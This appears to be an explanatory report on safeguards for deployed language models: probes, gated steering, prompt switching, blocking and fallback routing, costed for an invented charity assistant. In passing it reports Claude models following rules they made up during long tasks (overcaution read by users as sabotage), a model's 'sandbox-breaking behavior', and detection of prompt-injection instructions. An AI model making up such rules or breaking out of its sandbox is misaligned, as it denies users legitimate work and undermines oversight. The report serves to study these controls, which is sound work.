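The probe readings should be treated with some caution if the limits worked by changing activations. A probe is trained to detect distress in an unmodified model, so an intervention that shifts the activations may also shift the probe's score, regardless of the model's condition. That may be why Anthropic also looked at outward signs. It is an open question whether the model experiences anything when it shows those signs, and Anthropic does not claim to answer it in the card.

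The reasoning failures matter to an operator even apart from the question of welfare. Steering a model towards refusal gives it a definite behaviour to produce. It is much harder to make the model worse at one kind of engineering while keeping everything else normal, because the abilities that help to build a training pipeline also help with ordinary programming. If the intervention is too strong, the model may repeat the same reasoning without making progress, which wastes computation and would probably make an attentive user suspicious. Fallback avoids this problem because Opus 4.8 works normally, at its own level of ability.

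Anthropic also interviewed Claude models about the plan and gave them internal documents on the safeguards. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic thinks the central ones were resolved before the launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the original limits but still has some objections. It is hard to know how much weight to give these answers. According to the card, Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asks Anthropic to check them against evidence about its internal states.

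### Fallback in later Claude models

Anthropic has kept the combination of an activation probe, a second classifier and a visible switch to another model. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, came close to Fable 5's general ability at half the price, though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) places it behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Opus 5's activations on every request, and the system falls back to Opus 4.8 when it flags an exchange as a cybersecurity risk, which happens less often than on Fable 5. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models.

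Fable 5.2, released in November, has a fallback model that depends on the subject of the request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. In June, Anthropic's rule was to use the most recent Opus model. That rule works less well as the Opus models improve, because a good fallback has to be weak in the area that triggered it. Opus 5 already passes risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so it would be a poor fallback for them.

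In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks alone can't show whether the detector became more accurate or just less strict.

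Anthropic has moved its limit on AI research into training. It held back the models' progress in a few skills, such as improving language model architectures and writing very fast code for AI chips, so that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are about as good at them as Opus 5.5. This time Anthropic announced the limit in the launch post. A limit set in training needs no detector, so there are no false triggers and nothing to switch on in secret. It also applies to everyone, including the vetted users of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic can't lift it for a single trusted laboratory as it could with a gate. Anthropic says related skills such as general programming did not suffer.

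The June episode still affected how users interpreted the model's mistakes. In late November, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their projects, particularly in machine learning. One of them, the startup founder Pietro Schirano, released a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude. Anthropic denied the accusation and said it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026). Arbus attributed the new complaints to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up during a long task. He said the same thing happened with Opus 5.5, which didn't have the training limits, and in Anthropic's own work.

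Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, finds the evidence for sabotage poor. Some users had confronted Claude and taken its apology as a confession, but a chatbot will apologise for almost anything, including a correct decision. Still, he traces the suspicion largely to the hidden limits in Fable 5. Anthropic had once weakened answers without notice, and five months later it had no simple way to prove to a frustrated developer that it had not deliberately weakened a bad answer.

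## Latency, cost, errors and upkeep in one deployment

In this invented deployment, the housing charity's assistant has grown into a national service that answers a million messages a day. The error rates are also invented. One message in a hundred asks for advice on the user's own legal dispute, which the charity forbids the assistant to give. The detector flags 90% of these messages and 1% of the rest.

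Of the 10,000 messages a day about legal disputes, the detector catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. It also fires on 9,900 of the other 990,000 messages, a false trigger rate of 1%. The action therefore runs 18,900 times a day, and slightly more than half of those are mistakes. If the errors are independent, a user who sends ten messages on other topics has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false trigger (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

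### What happens to the 9,900

If the charity blocks flagged messages, all 9,900 users get a fixed notice instead of an answer. Blocking is the harshest treatment but also the easiest for users to report, because they can all see that something stopped the reply. If one in a hundred complained, the charity would get about 100 reports a day.

With routing, another model answers all 9,900. If they are told about the switch, they can report it. Otherwise, they may notice only a change of tone, as some ChatGPT users did.

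Steering towards refusal would stop most of the 9,900 users from getting an answer. When Lee and colleagues applied their refusal vector to every prompt, Hermes 2 Pro refused 91.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.0% without it. At that rate, the vector would cause refusals for about 9,000 of the users. They would see the refusal, but it would look like the model's own decision, so any who complained would probably call the assistant overcautious. The other 900 or so might get a slightly odd answer and have no reason to suspect anything.

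Prompt switching does less damage. The safety sentence that Dherin and colleagues tested on Gemma 3 1B raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points, which would be about 800 of the 9,900. The comparison with steering is rough because the models and requests differ. Most of the remaining users would get a usable answer, perhaps with an irrelevant paragraph about free legal advice, and few would report that.

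The 1,000 misses are much harder to find under any of the four actions. A tenant who gets forbidden legal advice is probably pleased to have it, and if it is wrong she may not find out until she is in court, so the charity has to look for misses itself. Staff would find, on average, about one miss in every 1,000 unflagged messages they read at random, whereas about half of flagged messages are false triggers. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false triggers, and may keep adjusting the detector to flag fewer messages without noticing that misses are increasing.

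### When each design can act

A gate in an early layer can act during the same forward pass that processes the message, so steering can change even the first word of the reply. Prefix caching complicates this slightly because the server doesn't recompute cached tokens, so it has fresh activations only for the new part of the conversation. A gate tuned on averages over whole prompts would then be averaging over less text, unless the operator stores its earlier readings.

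A text classifier can run before the model, which makes every user wait for it, or at the same time as the model. If they run together, the server can hold back the first words of the reply until the classifier finishes. This often adds no delay, but it wastes the model's work on the 18,900 flagged messages.

*vLLM.hook*, an IBM Research presentation (Ko and Chen, 2026), contains the only direct timing of the two kinds of detector. Ko and Chen used IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and tried to detect instructions planted in a prompt to hijack the model. A run without detection took 1.060 seconds. Reading the model's internal attention scores raised this to 1.072 seconds (1% more), and asking the same model in a second call raised it to 1.153 seconds (9% more). A small dedicated classifier would presumably take less time than a second call to an 8-billion-parameter model.

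The detector's delay can matter more than the action's because it applies to every message. If a classifier adds 50 milliseconds to each of the million messages and the action adds one second to each of the 18,900 flagged ones, the classifier adds 50 milliseconds to the average wait and the action adds about 19.

### How a prompt switch affects the prefix cache

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, stores computation in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it identifies each block by a code calculated from the block's tokens and the code of the block before it. If one word changes near the start of a conversation, every later code changes too, and the server can't find the stored blocks.

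Suppose a conversation has an 800-token system prompt and 1,200 tokens of earlier messages, all cached, and the tenant adds a 100-token message. Suppose also that the charity's special instruction is 160 tokens long. The table shows how many tokens the server has to read before it can start to reply.

| What the server does | Tokens to read |
|---|---|
| Replies normally, or steers | 100 |
| Adds the instruction after the tenant's message | 260 |
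| Puts the instruction before the system prompt | 2,260 |
| The same, with the changed system prompt already in the cache | 1,300 |
| Sends the conversation to a second model | 2,100 |
| The same, with the system prompt already in that model's cache | 1,300 |

The rows with 1,300 tokens are the realistic ones for a busy service, because a flagged message arrives about every five seconds, which should keep the alternative system prompt in the cache. The server still has to reread the earlier messages, because it has never processed them after that prompt or with that model. Prompt switching and routing are therefore about equally slow to start, unless one model is much faster.

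An instruction placed at the end, like Dong and colleagues' warning to agents, avoids most of this delay. The model may give it less weight than one in the system prompt, so the operator has to test whether it works as well.

Switching back also requires extra processing. If the tenant's next message doesn't trigger the detector, the server returns to the original prompt, whose cached conversation lacks the latest exchange. With a 300-token reply, the server has to read 400 tokens that would otherwise have been cached.

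An extra instruction has very little effect on speed once the reply has started. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that, for Llama 2 7B, a 100-token steering prompt before a 20-token request accounts for 84% of the computation needed to read the input but adds only 0.4% to the computation for each token of the reply.

### Measured overheads of steering

The same calculation gives an added vector an overhead of about 0.00003%. Measured slowdowns are much larger, and they vary widely.

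Jin and colleagues timed a plain steering vector and their own learned method, FLAS, on Gemma 2 9B. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used the same model to compare three methods that change selected parts of the activations. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, used a vLLM server to run a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained from Qwen. They steered with all-zero vectors so that the replies stayed the same length and only the computation changed. Ko and Chen timed a vector on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

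| Test | Model | Hardware and batch size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, plain vector | Gemma 2 9B | A100, 1 | Reading 5% slower, writing unchanged |
| Jin and colleagues, FLAS | Gemma 2 9B | A100, 1 | Reading 64% slower, writing 39% slower |
| Feng and colleagues, three methods | Gemma 2 9B | H100, 1 | 3% to 12% slower |
| Ko and Chen, one vector | Phi-3 Mini | Not stated | 1.5% slower |
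| Xu and colleagues, one layer | DeepSeek/Qwen 1.5B | A6000, many requests | 4% to 10% fewer tokens per second |
| Xu and colleagues, all 28 layers | DeepSeek/Qwen 1.5B | A6000, many requests | 6% to 12% fewer tokens per second |
| Xu and colleagues, all 28 layers | DeepSeek/Qwen 1.5B | A6000, 1 | 16% to 21% fewer tokens per second |

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports the least favourable result for ordinary activation steering. On one H100 with a batch size of 1, steering took about 15 milliseconds per token, compared with 10 without it, and the gap grew with larger batches. The paper proposes a rival method that runs at almost normal speed because it edits the stored computation for the prompt once instead of intervening at every token.

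Most of these tests leave out the gate, but *Dr. No* (2026) includes it. The paper steers a model that answers questions about images so that it declines questions it can't answer. Ten questions took 847 milliseconds with gated steering and 839 without. The difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs (11 to 12 milliseconds), so the gate and vector together added almost no time. They added half a gigabyte to the original 14.8 gigabytes of memory, because this method uses a sparse autoencoder, which is much larger than a single vector.

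Differences in software probably explain most of the spread. A fast server records the sequence of GPU operations in advance and replays it for each token. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that the usual way of attaching steering code to a model works only when the server doesn't use such recordings. Their plug-in builds the steering into the recording instead. Model size also matters, since a fixed delay is a larger share of the time when the model is small. Feng and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 3.5% on Llama 3.3 70B compressed to 4 bits per weight.

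A simple vector on well-written serving software should therefore slow the charity's system by a few per cent at most, and FLAS by a good deal more. Jin and colleagues expect that better code could reduce FLAS's slowdown on the 9-billion-parameter model to about 20%, but they have not shown this. Reply length will often affect response time more than any of these overheads, since a two-sentence refusal takes much less time to generate than a page of explanation.

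### Steering one request in a batch

A server handles many users at once by combining their requests into a batch and passing it through the model. It must add the vector only to the flagged requests in that batch. *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in by Alan Cooney in a UK government code repository, does this using the list vLLM keeps of the boundaries between requests in each batch.

Suppose three tenants share a batch. The server is processing a five-token message from the first and generating the next token for each of the other two, so it stacks the activations into seven rows, with boundaries at 0, 5, 6 and 7. If only the second tenant's message is about a legal dispute, the plug-in adds the vector to just the sixth row. Another request in the same batch could get a different vector at a different strength.

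If the operator splits a model across several GPUs, vLLM-lens applies the vector on each GPU that shares a layer's work, since they all need the same altered activations. It reads activations from only one of these GPUs because the copies are identical.

Steering one request still delays the whole batch, because each pass through the model takes as long as its slowest step. If 1.89% of messages trigger steering and a batch contains 64 random requests, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them needs the vector (1 − 0.9811⁶⁴). Gated steering can therefore slightly slow responses for users whose messages don't trigger it, whereas a block or a second model on separate hardware doesn't.

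To access an open model's activations, operators also need serving software that exposes them. Ko, Fang and colleagues built their plug-in because vLLM alone doesn't let operators change activations. vLLM can extract them, but according to the plug-in's code repository, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, this requires loading an extra draft model, which leaves less memory for the prefix cache. With the plug-in, a request can specify its own vector, strength and layers.

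This suits a text classifier, which can choose the vector before the model starts. A gate that decides mid-run, like the one in Conditional Activation Steering, needs more support. EasySteer offers context-dependent triggers, but vLLM-lens users would have to edit its source code or send two requests, one to extract the activations and a second to add the vector if a probe fires. The prefix cache would make the second request fairly quick.

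None of this helps an operator who rents Claude or GPT-6 through an API and has to choose among the other three actions.

### What each part costs

An operator pays once to set up a category, then for each message the detector checks, and again for each message that triggers the action.

Setting up a steering vector takes little computing time. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs of good and bad answers for each of seven tasks and processed them all in about 15 minutes on one H100. Their method did nearly as well with 300 to 500 pairs. The operator also has to find the right steering strength. Feng and colleagues recommend searching for it on 50 to 100 examples, which took about five minutes for one task. Writing or collecting the examples probably costs more than the GPU time.

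Jin and colleagues point out that speed tests of prompting leave out the work of writing the prompt. For AxBench, the benchmark on which prompting did so well, GPT-4o-mini wrote a tailored prompt for each concept, following a set of instructions and sometimes adding examples. The good results therefore depended on a more capable model, and each new concept needed another call to it. For one legal category, a single call costs next to nothing. Checking that the prompt works takes longer than the call, but a steering vector needs the same check.

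To price the running costs, assume the charity uses Claude Fable 5.2. It costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The conversation is the one in the earlier example, and every reply has 300 tokens. A normal reply then costs

2,000 × $0.20/million + 100 × $8/million + 300 × $40/million = $0.0132

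or $13,200 a day for a million messages. This leaves out the surcharge for storing text in the cache, which Anthropic sets at a quarter of the normal input price for five minutes of storage.

The charity could use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the detector. Emergent's June guide, *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*, lists its price per million tokens as $1 for input, $5 for output and $0.10 for cached text. If Haiku reads the same conversation and gives a five-token verdict, each check costs $0.000325, or $325 a day.

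The same guide lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 for input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached text. At these prices, and assuming the detector finishes before the main model starts, the flagged messages would cost the following.

| Action | One flagged message | 18,900 flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0132 | $249 |
| Block | $0 | $0 |
| Instruction after the tenant's message | $0.0145 | $274 |
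| Changed system prompt | $0.0226 | $427 |
| Fallback to Opus 4.8 | $0.0144 | $272 |

Opus 4.8 costs less per token than Fable 5.2, but the fallback costs slightly more than a normal reply because Opus must process 1,200 tokens of earlier messages that Fable had already cached. If the conversation stays with Opus, later messages cost $0.0090 each instead of $0.0132, so the saving on the next message covers the extra cost of switching. Changing the system prompt is the most expensive option here because the more expensive model must process the earlier messages again.

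All these differences are small. Even the changed system prompt adds only $178 to a daily bill of $13,200. The detector adds $325 because it checks every message, so an operator who wants to save money has more reason to look first at the detector, where a cascade or a probe can help, and to choose the action for reasons other than cost.

Steering has no row in the table because Anthropic doesn't offer it to customers. If the charity ran its own server, steering would add at most a few per cent to the GPU time for flagged replies, and perhaps save some time when the model gives a short refusal. The main expense would be running a server that can handle a million messages a day.

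### After a model update

A new version of the main model can affect every part of the system, but some parts need much more work than others. For steering, the operator has to collect new activations, recalculate the vector and search again for layers and strengths that work. An old probe may still work, but the operator has to recheck its threshold. FLAS needs a newly trained network for each model.

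The finance company Ramp went through this when it built a public demonstration of steering. Ramp Labs reports that steering the early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B damaged the grammar, and steering the late layers made the text less fluent without changing its subject much. Only a few middle layers worked, and the model drifted into Mandarin if the vector was too strong. According to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026), Ramp then moved to Gemma 3 27B and tested 1,280 configurations to find good settings. A minor update should need less work than this move to a different model family. Ramp also wanted to steer towards many concepts, whereas the charity needs only one behaviour.

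Configuration files for such systems are equally specific. An example from Ko, Fang and colleagues lists 41 components of Granite 3.1 8B for the detector to read. The same list is unlikely to work on another model.

When the charity switches to a new model, it can keep a fixed refusal message unchanged. It can also reuse the prompt and a classifier that reads only requests, but it still needs to test both. The new model may follow the old instruction too strictly or too loosely, and a classifier that also reads replies may do worse if the new model writes differently. With routing, the charity has two models to test, and an update to either can change which is better for legal questions.

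To measure a detector catch rate of about 90% with a standard error of one percentage point, the charity needs 900 labelled messages about legal disputes, since √(0.9 × 0.1/900) = 0.01. Only one message in a hundred is about a legal dispute, so staff would have to label about 90,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many. They could search for likely examples instead, but would then tend to find the cases that are easy to recognise. The charity has to repeat this work for a probe each time the main model changes, but not for a text classifier that reads only requests, because the classifier's output doesn't depend on the main model. This is probably the largest difference in upkeep between the designs.

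### A new category and an unexplained refusal

If the charity also wants to stop the assistant from giving immigration advice, staff can add a paragraph to the prompt. With steering, they may be able to reuse the refusal vector and need only a new gate. For a behaviour other than refusal, they also need another vector and another search. In Feng and colleagues' tests on seven tasks, hardly any of the selected parts of the activations served more than one task, and the best strengths ranged from 8 to 100.

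Whichever action the charity uses, the new category needs examples for its detector and adds its own false triggers, about 9,900 more a day at the same error rate. The charity also has to decide what happens when both detectors fire. One prompt can cover both subjects, but two steering vectors may interfere with each other. EasySteer lets the operator add the vectors together or give one priority, but neither choice guarantees a sensible reply.

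In every design, the first step in tracing a fault is to find out whether the detector fired. If a tenant complains that the assistant refused to explain how deposit schemes work, the charity can check this only if it logs the detector's score, the threshold and the action for each message. After a block, that log is enough to explain the refusal. After routing, the log should also name the model that answered. After a prompt switch, staff can read the instruction and look for a sentence that the model might have taken too literally.

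With steering, operators can rerun a refused message without the vector. If the model answers normally several times in a row, the vector caused the refusal, but there is no written instruction they can check to find out why. They can only try other strengths or layers, or collect more examples.

The prefix cache could make a steering fault harder to trace. vLLM identifies a stored block by its tokens and a few other details, such as any images and any extra set of weights in use. Its documentation doesn't mention steering vectors. Unless a plug-in handles this, vLLM could reuse blocks computed under steering when the same conversation continues without it. The tenant's next answer might then be strangely reluctant even though the log shows that the detector didn't fire.

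Nobody appears to have reported this fault, but an operator can easily test for it by comparing replies with the cache on and off. vLLM can also prevent the mixing by giving a request a salt, a private label that keeps its blocks separate from everyone else's. But a request with its own salt can't reuse the cached system prompt that other requests share, so steering would lose some of its speed advantage.

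### The four actions compared

In the table, M marks entries based on published measurements or an operator's reported experience, and R marks entries based on reasoning or the invented deployment. The entries exclude the detector's own delay and cost, which apply to every row.

| Action | Latency | Cost of a flagged message | Upkeep after a model update | Visibility of false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
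| Steer | Usually 0% to 12% slower with simple methods, but 50% in one test (M) | A little extra GPU time, on hardware the operator controls (R) | New vector, layers and strength (M) | Users see a refusal but not its cause (R) |
| Switch prompt | 1,300 tokens to read instead of 100, or 260 with the instruction at the end (R) | $0.0145 to $0.0226, compared with $0.0132 normally (R) | Same text, new tests (R) | Low, because the answer looks normal (R) |
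| Block | No added delay (R) | Nothing if the detector runs first (R) | None for the message itself (R) | High, because every user sees the notice (R) |
| Route | 1,300 tokens for the second model to read (R) | $0.0144 with Opus 4.8 (R) | New tests when either model changes (R) | High with a notice (R), low without one (M) |
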